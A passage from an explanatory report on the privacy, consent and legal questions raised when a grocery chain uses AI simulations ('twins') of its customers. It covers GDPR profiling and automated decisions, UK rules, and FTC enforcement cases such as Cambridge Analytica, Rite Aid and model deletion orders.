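The twins ranked the six practices in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. So they may help a company choose the less objectionable of two designs, but not estimate how many customers would object or which ones.

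*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested the idea on different people, with newer models. It used 1,000 participants from five published studies about sharing data with chatbots and AI agents. Nine language models predicted each person's answers from that person's experience with AI, attitudes to privacy and, where available, demographics. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 40.4%. With no information about the person, the models averaged about 35%.

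People's stated attitudes alone were often less useful than their experience with AI, because those who say they worry about privacy may share their data anyway. The models did worst with people who used AI the most. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treated familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share. Larger models and more reasoning made little difference, so the stronger models now available may not solve the problem.

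The 40.4% is a little better than it sounds, because most questions had four or five possible answers and a near miss counted as wrong. The models also had no data on each person's earlier privacy decisions, which might have been a better guide. Even so, the results confirm that a company can't rely on a twin to predict what a particular customer would agree to.

A perfect prediction of a member's answer wouldn't be consent either. You may be certain that your neighbour would lend you her ladder, but you still have to ask before taking it. The chain would also have to simulate a member to find out whether she was willing to be simulated.

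### What one person's refusal changes

If the chain asks properly and a member says no, it will not build her twin, but it will still know almost as much about people like her. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 members in a segment, or 30%, would accept a certain offer. If one of those 600 withdraws her data, the estimate falls to 599 ÷ 1,999, or 29.965%, a change of about 0.035 percentage points. If someone who would have rejected the offer withdraws instead, the estimate rises by only about 0.015 points.

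Mass refusal has less effect than one might expect. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the true figure, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the share who would accept and *n* is the number of people in the data. With 2,000 members, it is about 1.0 percentage point. If half of them refuse, it rises to about 1.4. Even if nine in ten refuse, it is only 3.2, which is precise enough for many marketing decisions.

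This assumes that members who refuse resemble those who consent. If 35% of consenting members would accept the offer but only 25% of those who refuse would, the chain's estimate for the refusers will be ten percentage points too high, and collecting more data from consenting members won't correct it. The chain may still apply that estimate to someone who refused.

In 2014, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, whose work Bonagiri and colleagues draw on, called this problem the "tyranny of the minority". What a few people disclose about themselves can reveal the same thing about the many who don't. One of their examples was the American retailer Target, which learned to predict pregnancy from the purchases of customers who had joined its baby-shower registry. It could then predict which other women were pregnant, even if they hadn't told it.

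The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls it a violation of *predictive privacy* when someone uses data about many other people to predict sensitive information about a person without her knowledge or against her will, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect people's lives. Ordinary consent doesn't prevent this, because those other people agreed to share their data.

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the law. Privacy law mostly regulates the relationship between a company and the person whose data it collects, but data also connect people who share a characteristic. In one of her examples, the police use one man's tattoo to identify another man as a suspected gang member. The first man's consent would not protect the second man.

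Customer twins make the problem worse. The Columbia twins gained little accuracy from anything beyond demographics, so if a member withholds her shopping history but the chain knows her age and postcode, it may still predict her behaviour nearly as well as that of a member who agreed to everything.

### What differential privacy protects

An engineer might propose *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a result can depend on any one person's data. A method *M* satisfies it if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's records, and for any set of possible results *S*,

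Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Pr means probability, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including or changing one person's records can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. The chain could achieve this for the segment of 2,000 members by adding random noise to the estimated 30%, typically about half a percentage point, which is less than the sampling error.

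This would help prevent an outsider from finding out whether a member's records were in the data. Using the same technique in training would limit what someone could extract about her from a model's weights. The chain could still learn that about 30% of people like her accept the offer, and treat her accordingly.

Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, in their 2014 textbook on differential privacy, give the example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study would have found this whether or not he took part, so differential privacy doesn't count the higher premium as a loss of privacy. The guarantee is useful, but it works by keeping the results almost the same whether or not any one person takes part, so refusing does almost nothing to protect a person from the effects of what the study finds.

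### Letting members decide together

If one person's refusal barely affects what a company learns about a group, the group could decide together. Medical research offers a precedent. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, largely hoping for help with diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and some of that work contradicted the tribe's beliefs about its origins. The university settled with the tribe in 2010. Some Indigenous communities now require researchers to get the community's approval as well as each participant's consent.

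One proposal for commercial data is to let members appoint a data trust to negotiate for them, much as a trade union does. Viljoen favours democratic institutions that could approve a socially useful project without everyone's consent, or prohibit a harmful one even if many people had consented. Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier would extend purpose limitation to trained models, so that a company couldn't freely reuse a model for a purpose other than the one it was built for. This would protect people who never gave any data, without requiring them to organise.

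Collective consent also has problems. Members of a supermarket loyalty scheme may have nothing else in common. A majority could approve personalised discounts because it expected to gain, leaving a minority to pay more. If the supermarket chooses and pays the members' representatives, they may approve whatever it proposes. A collective decision also shouldn't allow staff to simulate a member who has refused.

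A reasonable compromise is to let a members' panel stop uses of the simulator but not consent on anyone's behalf. The chain could choose the panel by lot, with extra places for the groups a proposal would affect most, and publish the panel's decisions. For example, the chain would have to convince the panel before simulating a general price rise, because the result would change prices for people who never agreed to take part.

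### The grocery chain's consent choices

Lending data and being simulated need separate permissions. A member may be happy to contribute to a sales statistic but dislike the idea of staff questioning a copy of her, or she may enjoy having a twin but object if it affects her offers. The chain could introduce the choices like this:

> We would like to use software that guesses how members might respond to our ideas. It can be wrong. Your points and discounts stay the same whatever you choose. If you allow us to create a simulated version of you, you can see what we ask it and delete it at any time. We will ask you again after 12 months.

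| Choice shown to the member | If she does nothing |
|---|---|
| Use my purchases, with my name removed, to study what groups of members buy. This includes training a shared model, but staff may not use it to imitate me. | Yes, after advance notice and a chance to opt out |
| Use this complaint, with my name and order number removed, to simulate a customer and test your chatbot. Delete the simulated conversation afterwards. | No |
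| Create a simulated version of me from my last 12 months of purchases and ask it about weekly offers. Report only group results. | No |
| Use its answers to choose which offers you send me. | No |
| Let the supplier named here run my simulation for you, but not for anyone else. | No |

The first choice is an opt-out, which suits a company that relies on legitimate interests, but the chain shouldn't present it as consent. The chain might also be able to run the chatbot test on an opt-out basis, but the test needs only about a thousand complaints, so the chain can ask for consent instead. If it asks, it must accept a refusal. It should ask about a complaint after resolving it, and about offers when the member opens that part of the app, so that she doesn't face every question when she signs up.

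The form does not ask members to let the chain use a twin to set their own discounts. If people who expected larger discounts agreed to this, the chain could infer that those who refused were willing to pay more. The legal scholar Scott Peppet calls this process unravelling. Once enough people disclose information to their advantage, others are judged unfavourably for staying silent. The chain should also promise not to ask any simulation about health, religion or politics, and not to treat a refusal as information about the member.

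One person's "yes" can't authorise a simulation of the whole household, so the chain could ask every adult who uses a shared card or leave shared cards out. It should show each consenting member some of her twin's answers before staff use the twin, and let her change her mind. It should also explain that deleting her twin removes her profile immediately, but that her purchases may still influence the shared model until the chain retrains it.

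Before launching the form, the chain should try it on a few hundred real members and ask them a week later what they agreed to. If many of them don't know that staff will question a simulation of them, the chain should rewrite the form and ask again.

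## Checking whether European rules on profiling and automated decisions apply

A member who agrees to have a twin still has some protection against what the chain does with the twin's answers. The GDPR imposes general duties on anyone who profiles people and a much stricter rule on certain automated decisions. A company that simulates identifiable customers is almost always profiling them. The stricter rule applies far less often, and it can be hard to tell when it does.

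### Two definitions to keep apart

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling to include any automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's economic situation, preferences or behaviour. Using a member's twin to predict whether she would pay more for nappies fits this definition closely. The main EU guidance is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EDPB later endorsed. Under these guidelines, processing can still count as profiling when an employee takes part.

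Sorting customers into groups isn't always profiling. The Working Party gives the example of a business that classifies its customers by age or gender to get an overview, without predicting anything about an individual. A segment persona built from such totals can stay outside the definition. Simulating the chain's members one by one and counting the answers is harder to fit within this example, because the chain would be making 300,000 predictions about individuals. It could still argue that it only wants the total, since the example depends partly on purpose.

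Profiling is lawful if the company has a legal ground, tells people about it, keeps the profiles accurate and respects their right to object. The Working Party describes three stages of profiling: collecting data, finding correlations, and applying them to a person. The company must comply at every stage, so its duties begin when it collects data, before it uses any prediction.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement and that have a legal effect on them or "similarly significantly" affect them. These decisions are prohibited unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent, so a company's legitimate interests are not enough. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the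 decision.

Automated decisions can have serious effects. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, Uber automatically suspended drivers with low customer ratings and drivers it suspected of fraud. It permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

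### When a prediction is itself the decision

Often one company produces a prediction and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

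The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't have the information. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

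The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders used the score. The same prediction could therefore be a decision at one company and background information at another.

A simulated answer resembles a credit score. SCHUFA predicted how a borrower would behave from the behaviour of people with similar characteristics, and a population model does much the same for shoppers. Suppose a vendor simulates each member and marks some as "would stay without the discount", and the chain's staff withdraw the discount from nearly everyone marked this way. The mark then determines the outcome as much as SCHUFA's score did.

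But the Court was dealing with a refused loan, which is not comparable to losing a 50-cent discount on a packet of coffee. Its concern about a gap also arose because one company produced the score and another used it. If the chain runs the simulator itself, a regulator can examine the chain's decision directly and ask how much influence the staff had.

The form of a twin's answer also affects how much an employee has to judge. If the twin replies with a paragraph about being annoyed but probably staying, the employee has to interpret it and weigh it against other information, but has little left to weigh if software has already turned it into a yes or a no on the member's record.

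The SCHUFA reasoning would probably cover a bank that bases credit limits on predictions from its customers' twins, even if an employee formally approves each limit. A grocer can no longer rely on the defence that its twins' predictions are only advisory, but most of its decisions will still fall outside Article 22 because their effects are too small.

### What counts as human involvement

A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but only if that person has real influence over it. An employee who routinely applies whatever the software recommends does not meet this condition. The Working Party expects the person to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

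Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published more detailed tests in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the reviewer must understand the system's limitations and assess every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's decisions unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. The draft doesn't bind companies in the EU, but it is a sensible guide to what "meaningful" requires there too.

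Reviewing one week's offers for 300,000 members at 30 seconds per member would take 2,500 hours, a full week's work for more than 60 employees. The chain is unlikely to pay for that. If it picks a message or price for each member, it should assume that software makes those decisions alone and that Article 22 will apply whenever the effect is serious enough.

Human review is more realistic for rare decisions, such as closing the account of a member suspected of abusing refunds. The chain should record how often reviewers reject the software's recommendation. A rejection rate near zero might mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody reads them, so the chain could add a few deliberately wrong ones to check whether reviewers catch them.

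### When an advert or a price affects someone significantly

The Working Party considers an effect significant if it could seriously change someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Its examples include decisions about credit, jobs, health services and university places. It says most targeted advertising, such as a mainstream fashion advert aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in Brussels, doesn't have a significant effect. Rijo (2026) also concludes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that Article 22 doesn't affect most advertising.

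The answer can change if the profiling is intrusive, if people wouldn't expect or want it, or if the advertiser exploits a known vulnerability. The Working Party gives the example of someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans. An ICO example closer to groceries is recommendations that nudge teenagers towards unhealthy eating because profiling found them susceptible. Recital 71 of the GDPR also says that decisions covered by Article 22 should not concern a child.

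Simulation could make it easier to exploit such weaknesses. An ordinary advertising system has to show people adverts to learn which ones work. The chain could instead test 200 wordings on the twin of a member who is trying to drink less, then send her the one that seems most likely to make her buy wine. A wine coupon may affect her significantly even though it is trivial for most members. The twin's prediction could easily be wrong, but a chain that chose its wording this way would struggle to argue that it expected no significant effect.

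The Working Party accepts that personalised pricing can have a significant effect, for example if "prohibitively high prices effectively bar someone" from a product. Charging one member of a grocer's loyalty scheme ten cents more for milk than another would rarely have that effect. The ICO's threshold looks lower. In its draft, the ICO says dynamic pricing and discriminatory offers may significantly affect people's choices, and it doesn't require that anyone be priced out.

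Small differences can also add up. If the chain withdraws a €3 weekly discount from a member because simulations with her twin suggest she would tolerate the loss, she pays €156 more over a year. A wealthy member might not notice, but a family on benefits would, especially if the chain had the only shop nearby. The Working Party's reference to prolonged effects is a reason to judge the annual total rather than a single week's loss.

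Article 22 can apply even when a company bases a decision on other people's behaviour. The Working Party gives the example of a credit card company that lowers a customer's limit after analysing other people who live in the same area and use the same shops, rather than the customer's own repayment history. It says this could significantly affect the customer. The chain would be doing something similar if it based a member's discount on a segment persona.

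### One design chosen for everyone

Article 22 is much less useful when a company simulates its customers individually but treats them all the same. Suppose the chain wants to spend less on discounts and has two designs. Design A makes every discount slightly smaller. Design B keeps the discounts but offers them only in the app.

1. Software gives the model each member's record and asks whether she would leave under either design.
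2. The software counts the answers and deletes the individual predictions.
3. The totals suggest that A would lose 9,000 of the 300,000 members, spread evenly across age groups. B would lose only 6,000, but 3,000 of them would be among the 15,000 members over 75.
4. A manager sees the totals, chooses B and introduces it in every shop.

The chain profiles its members in the first step, but it never makes an automated decision about any of them, because a human manager chose one design for everyone. When a till later rejects a paper coupon, it applies a rule that a person set in advance, and under the ICO's draft that is not a decision by the system. If the simulation is right, a fifth of the members over 75 will leave, compared with 3% under A, and none of them will have an automated decision to contest.

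There is a good case for treating this as ordinary product research, which shops have always done. Everyone gets the same offer, so members can compare it with a competitor's, and journalists and consumer groups can criticise it. Article 22's remedies don't fit either, because an employee can't reconsider a common shelf price for one shopper without creating a personal price. The chain still needs a legal ground for the simulation, and discrimination and consumer law still apply to the result. The simulation could protect older members, since without it the manager might have chosen B without knowing how many would leave.

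The argument against this is that Article 22 applies too late, after the company has made the important choice. In SCHUFA, the Court refused to treat the credit score as only preparation for the bank's decision, because companies could then have avoided Article 22. A simulation can be just as decisive for a product design. Under the ICO's draft, people who design a system are too far removed from individual decisions to count as human involvement, but the rules they set don't count as automated decisions either. The odd result is that members can't rely on the designers' choices as a safeguard or challenge them as automated decisions.

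A shopper can also exaggerate in a survey how much prices matter to her, but not when the chain questions her twin instead.

The comparison with SCHUFA only partly holds, because the credit score was about one borrower and largely decided her application, whereas the manager would almost certainly have chosen the same design if the simulation had left out any one member. The critics are right about the timing, but an individual right to contest a decision is a poor remedy for an effect on a whole group.

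A *data protection impact assessment* fits better. This is a written study of the risks to people, which the GDPR requires before any processing likely to put them at high risk. The chain should do one before running the simulation, and should give the manager the simulation's results by age and income as well as the totals. The manager could still choose B, but would know which members were likely to leave.

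### How the UK's rules differ

If the chain opened shops in Britain, it would have more freedom to automate decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* says the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO, which describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

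The British test still depends on whether a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and whether a human was meaningfully involved. The new articles, published in *Rights of the data subject*, also require anyone judging the human's involvement to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This makes it harder to argue that an employee who approves a twin's prediction without understanding it was meaningfully involved.

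EU and British rules differ more in what a company may do once the test is met. Unlike an EU retailer, a British retailer can rely on legitimate interests if they pass the usual balancing test. The British retailer must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

Britain kept stricter limits on significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health or religion. Such decisions need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. If the chain inferred a member's health from her food shopping and used that to set her prices, and the effect was significant, it would need her explicit consent in both Britain and the EU.

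British ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, so the British and EU tests may come to differ. The EU's proposal to loosen Article 22 has not yet been adopted, and the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* called for clarifications to make the change "meaningful and legally sound".

The British guidance is also unsettled. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work on 30 September 2026, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". It also warns advertisers that they remain responsible when an AI agent runs their campaigns.

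The older guidance remains available until the March draft is final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling* (2022) states that using a profile to tailor marketing is a decision about the person, but that the law restricts it only if the effect is significant. A British retailer that sends each customer a different message should therefore defend the practice by showing that its effect is not significant, rather than by claiming that it made no decision.

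### The grocery chain's decision table

| Use | Is it profiling? | Does Article 22 apply in the EU? | What differs in the UK? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the chatbot on simulated complaints | Probably not, if the chain judges only the chatbot and deletes the conversations | No, because the test changes nothing for the member | Nothing |
| Choose a message for each member | Yes | Usually not; possibly for children, people in debt or others whose vulnerability the message exploits | If the effect is significant, safeguards can replace explicit consent, unless the decision uses sensitive data |
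| Choose a price for each member | Yes | Possibly, depending on the amount, the product and the alternatives nearby | As for messages, but the chain's interests must still outweigh the member's |
| Choose one shelf price for all | Yes, if the chain simulates members individually; no, if it uses only group totals | No, because it makes no decision about an individual | Nothing |

Article 22 didn't apply to the test, but it may well apply once the chatbot deals with real members, if it can refuse a refund that a member is owed with no employee involved. The Working Party counts a change to someone's rights under a contract as a legal effect. The chain should let the chatbot approve refunds but send any refusal to an employee who can overrule it.

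For individual prices, the chain would have to know which members a higher price would seriously affect, and its records don't show this reliably. A member with a small weekly shop might be short of money or might mostly eat out. The ICO's draft advises companies that can't confidently separate the two groups to apply the safeguards to everyone. In the EU, the chain would need every member's explicit consent before varying the prices of essentials such as baby milk, because personal prices aren't necessary for any contract.

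## What the US Federal Trade Commission requires of companies that model behaviour

The GDPR may not protect members who shop at the grocery chain's American stores, and Congress has never passed a comparable general privacy law. Some states give residents rights over their data, but the main national regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition. Its power over privacy comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce".

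Under Section 5, a company needs no legal ground to build a simulator of its customers, but it must not mislead them or harm them unfairly. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach. Instead it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. Most privacy cases end in settlements, so courts rarely review the FTC's reasoning. Section 5 does not give the FTC authority over banks.

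No FTC case appears to deal specifically with customer simulators, so a company has to reason from cases about personality scores, face recognition and the sale of customer records.

### The tests for deception and unfairness

Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's 2019 decision against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, sets out the test for deception. A company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC presumes that express claims are material.

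A grocery chain would fail the FTC's test for deception if it told members that it studied purchases only in groups and then built a simulation of each member. The FTC would have a harder case if the privacy notice never mentioned simulation, because it would have to show that the omission misled reasonable members about something they cared about.

A practice can be unfair under the FTC Act even if the company has made no false statement. Since 1994, the Act has defined an unfair practice as one that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small loss to many people can be substantial, but speculative or purely emotional harm usually isn't enough. A user who is upset to learn that a company has built a simulator of her would therefore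 have a weak case unless the simulator had also harmed her in some other way.

A company can act unfairly or deceptively by quietly changing its terms. In 2023 the FTC acted against 1Health, a genetic-testing company that had changed its privacy policy so it could share customers' data with more kinds of business, including supermarket chains. 1Health applied the new policy to data it had already collected, without telling customers or asking for their consent, and the FTC called this unfair. In 2024 FTC staff warned that a company could break the law in the same way by loosening its terms to use existing customer data for AI. If a retailer adds "we may simulate you" to its privacy notice in January, the change may not cover purchases customers made in December.

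### How Cambridge Analytica modelled people it had never surveyed

Cambridge Analytica's project is the closest to a customer simulator that the FTC has challenged. University researchers had found that the public pages people "liked" on Facebook could predict their scores on five personality traits. Cambridge Analytica wanted to use this method to profile American voters. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, paid people a few dollars to answer a survey and let an app collect their Facebook data. He trained an algorithm to predict their traits from their likes, then ran it on their Facebook friends, who had not answered the survey.

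According to Phillips, the app took data from between 250,000 and 270,000 users and between 50 and 65 million of their friends, or roughly 200 friends per user. Kogan's company matched the personality scores to voter records. The grocery chain would use the same technique if it interviewed 3,000 members, trained a model on their answers and shopping, and used the model to predict the opinions of the other 297,000.

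The FTC's finding against Cambridge Analytica covered only a small part of the project. Half of the survey's participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. Cambridge Analytica and Kogan then added a promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app still collected each user's Facebook ID, which links to a profile showing the user's name. The Commission found that the promise was deceptive and that the company had falsely claimed to take part in a transatlantic privacy scheme.

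In its complaint against Cambridge Analytica, the FTC did not allege unfairness, and the main deception charge concerned the app's users, not their friends. The decision therefore strongly supports claims against false promises of anonymity, but gives little support to people whom a company models from other people's answers. Cambridge Analytica was also bankrupt and never replied to the complaint, so nobody contested the facts or argued for a narrower remedy.

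The Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any work product, including algorithms and equations, "derived in whole or in part" from them, and banned it from using or benefiting from that material. Facebook had already demanded in 2015 that everyone involved destroy the data. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate certified that they had, but other people or organisations still held the data or models built from them.

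### From Everalbum to General Motors

In 2021 the FTC applied the same remedy to Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. Everalbum had told people it would not use face recognition on their photos unless they turned it on, but for most users it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. The company also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. It had combined faces from users' photos with public data sets to develop face-recognition technology. The FTC ordered it to delete the photos from closed accounts and every model developed with users' photos, including models partly trained on other data.

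WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. In 2022 the government alleged that the company had collected children's data without properly telling parents or getting their permission. WW paid $1.5 million, deleted the data and destroyed the algorithms built from them. The government could seek a penalty because its case relied on a separate law on children's privacy. The case gives a grocer a reason to keep children's and teenagers' accounts out of a simulator entirely.

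Rite Aid is the most useful case for judging an inaccurate simulator. The pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed customers, searched them or called the police. In its 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and that errors were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC treated this as unfair. Rite Aid had to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years and delete the images and the models built with them.

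A grocer could repeat Rite Aid's mistake without using cameras if its simulator predicted which members were likely to abuse refunds and staff treated those members as suspects. Members can't avoid an accusation they don't know is coming. After the Columbia experiments, a chain that used twins this way without testing them on different groups could hardly claim it had no warning. The comparison with Rite Aid is much weaker if the grocer only uses the simulator to choose a slogan.

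Avast sold antivirus software that it said would protect users from online tracking. Through a subsidiary called Jumpshot, it sold their detailed browsing records to more than 100 other companies. In 2024 the FTC obtained $16.5 million from Avast and banned it from selling browsing data for advertising. Avast also had to delete the data it had passed to Jumpshot and any products and algorithms derived from that data. The FTC alleged that Avast had described the data as anonymous and aggregated even though buyers could follow individual web browsers over time. The chain's coded till log also makes it possible to follow individuals over time.

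The FTC brought a case against General Motors and its OnStar service in January 2025 and finalised its order a year later. It alleged that GM used a misleading sign-up process, then collected precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles and sold it without proper consent. The FTC said insurers could use such data to set rates. The order bars GM from giving the data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must get express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from its vehicles, with some exceptions, and must let all American customers request a copy of their data and ask for its deletion. A similar order would suit a grocery chain whose members thought they were only joining a discount scheme, but whose purchases affected how other companies treated them.

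### Handing customers' photos to an AI developer

The FTC's March 2026 settlement with OkCupid, a dating app, and its affiliate Match Group Americas deals directly with customer data passed to an AI company. OkCupid's privacy policy listed the kinds of business that might receive users' data and promised to notify users and let them opt out before sharing it with anyone else. The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other information, and set no contractual limits on their use. The company had asked for the photos because OkCupid's founders had invested in it. Inside Privacy identifies the company as Clarifai, which develops face recognition.

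The order prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they use and share data. It involved no payment, and Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). In April, more than a decade after getting the photos, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted them. It told the office of a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them.

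A grocer can send its till log to a simulation vendor without deceiving customers if its notice allows service providers to process the data and the vendor works only for the grocer. Sharing is much harder to defend if the vendor also trains a general shopping model for other retailers, because the vendor is then using the records for its own business. The contract should forbid that, and the grocer should check that the vendor complies.

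### How a model deletion order works

A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to destroy both wrongly obtained data and the models built from it. The company has to identify the records the order covers, trace the models that used them, destroy both by a deadline and certify to the FTC that it has done so. The order often covers anything derived even partly from the records.

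The argument for making companies delete algorithms as well as data is that deleting only the data would let them keep what they gained from it. Once Kogan's algorithm had learned how Facebook likes relate to personality, Cambridge Analytica no longer needed the original survey answers to score new people. Requiring deletion also gives the FTC a serious sanction in cases where it can't impose a fine.

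If a customer twin relies only on a prompt, the chain can comply by deleting the member's records, her profile, the prompts and the logs of simulated conversations. If the chain trained an adapter on one member or segment, it can delete the adapter file and keep the underlying model.

A population model is harder to deal with. Suppose the chain trains one on all 300,000 members, and the FTC finds that it misled the 12,000 who live in the United States, whose records are 4% of the training data. Read literally, "in whole or in part" covers the entire model, including what it learned from the other 288,000 members. Unless engineers could reliably remove the influence of particular records, the chain would have to start again from a version trained before the American records were added.

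Read literally, the requirement could make a company delete a model that cost millions to train because of a handful of improper records, and critics can reasonably object that this is disproportionate. The FTC negotiates most of its orders and can define the covered models more narrowly. But Everalbum had to delete models that it had trained partly on public data, so a company can't assume it will keep a model just because some of the training data was lawful.

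It is also unclear how an order about algorithms would apply to material derived from the simulator. If the chain used simulated answers to train a second, smaller model, that model would also be partly based on the American records. So would the weekly offer that performed best with simulated members, though such an order probably wouldn't require the chain to stop using a slogan. Regulators also have trouble checking compliance, because a model's weights don't identify the people whose data shaped them. In practice, regulators depend on the company's own records and certification.

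The chain can limit the damage with little effort if it prepares before training. It can keep American and European records in separate training sets, save a copy of the model before training on each set, and log which records went into each version. It should also require its vendor to do the same. Amity's Large Behavior Model is small, so retraining a model like it would be inconvenient but not disastrous. A company that had spent a year tuning a much larger model would lose more work.

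### The study of surveillance pricing

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight firms to provide information for a study of *surveillance pricing*, which means using data about individual consumers to set the prices they see. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand such information without accusing anyone. The firms supply pricing tools and advice or handle consumer data. American Action Forum's *What the FTC Should Want to Know About “Surveillance Pricing”* lists them as Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, JPMorgan Chase, Task Software, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey.

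The FTC published its first findings on 17 January 2025, three days before the presidency changed hands. It reported that companies could use a person's location or browser history to target them with a different price for the same goods, and that companies track behaviour as detailed as mouse movements on a web page. FTC staff said the firms could also use inferred data. A simulator's prediction that a member would stay without her discount is data of this kind.

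The findings describe what these tools can do more than how often shops use them. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025) noted that the staff discussed only hypothetical uses. American Action Forum, which favours free markets, argued that using the word "surveillance" prejudged the result, and that the FTC shouldn't use the study to restrict how firms set prices unless those firms had colluded or obtained data illegally.

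Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became chairman days later, opposed releasing the study's early results. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) noted that the Commission had launched the study unanimously, and accused the outgoing Democratic majority of rushing them out for a press release. He promised a complete final report, but its status is unclear.

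The FTC still takes some interest in how companies model behaviour. In December 2025 Reuters reported that it was investigating the grocery-delivery company Instacart over an AI pricing tool. Consumer groups had found that Instacart showed shoppers different prices for the same item at the same shop. Instacart soon ended the tests. It had said that it didn't base the prices on personal data, a defence that a grocer using customer twins to set prices could not offer.

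### What has changed under the current Commission

The current Commission still pursues companies that break their privacy promises. It finalised the GM order without changes, although the previous Commission had proposed it. When it announced the OkCupid settlement, Christopher Mufarrige, who heads its consumer-protection bureau, said, "The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make."

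The FTC also pursues companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). Most of the customers they misled were businesses buying advertising. A year earlier, the FTC had finalised an order against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it had been only 53% accurate in a test on general text. Vendors that advertise a 95% match for their simulators should therefore be able to produce the tests behind that figure and explain what they measured.

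The Commission is more cautious about regulating AI on broader grounds. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write fake reviews, saying the order burdened AI innovation. In a proposed policy statement of July 2026, it warned companies against steering AI outputs to comply with state AI laws, because this might deceive consumers (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). But in October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer-protection investigation prompted by safety incidents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

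Ferguson's view of inferences may matter most for simulators. In December 2024 the FTC brought cases against two sellers of location data, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. Ferguson agreed that selling people's precise movements without their consent was unfair. He disagreed that sorting people into sensitive categories was a separate violation, and argued that the Act doesn't limit the inferences a company may draw from data it obtained lawfully.

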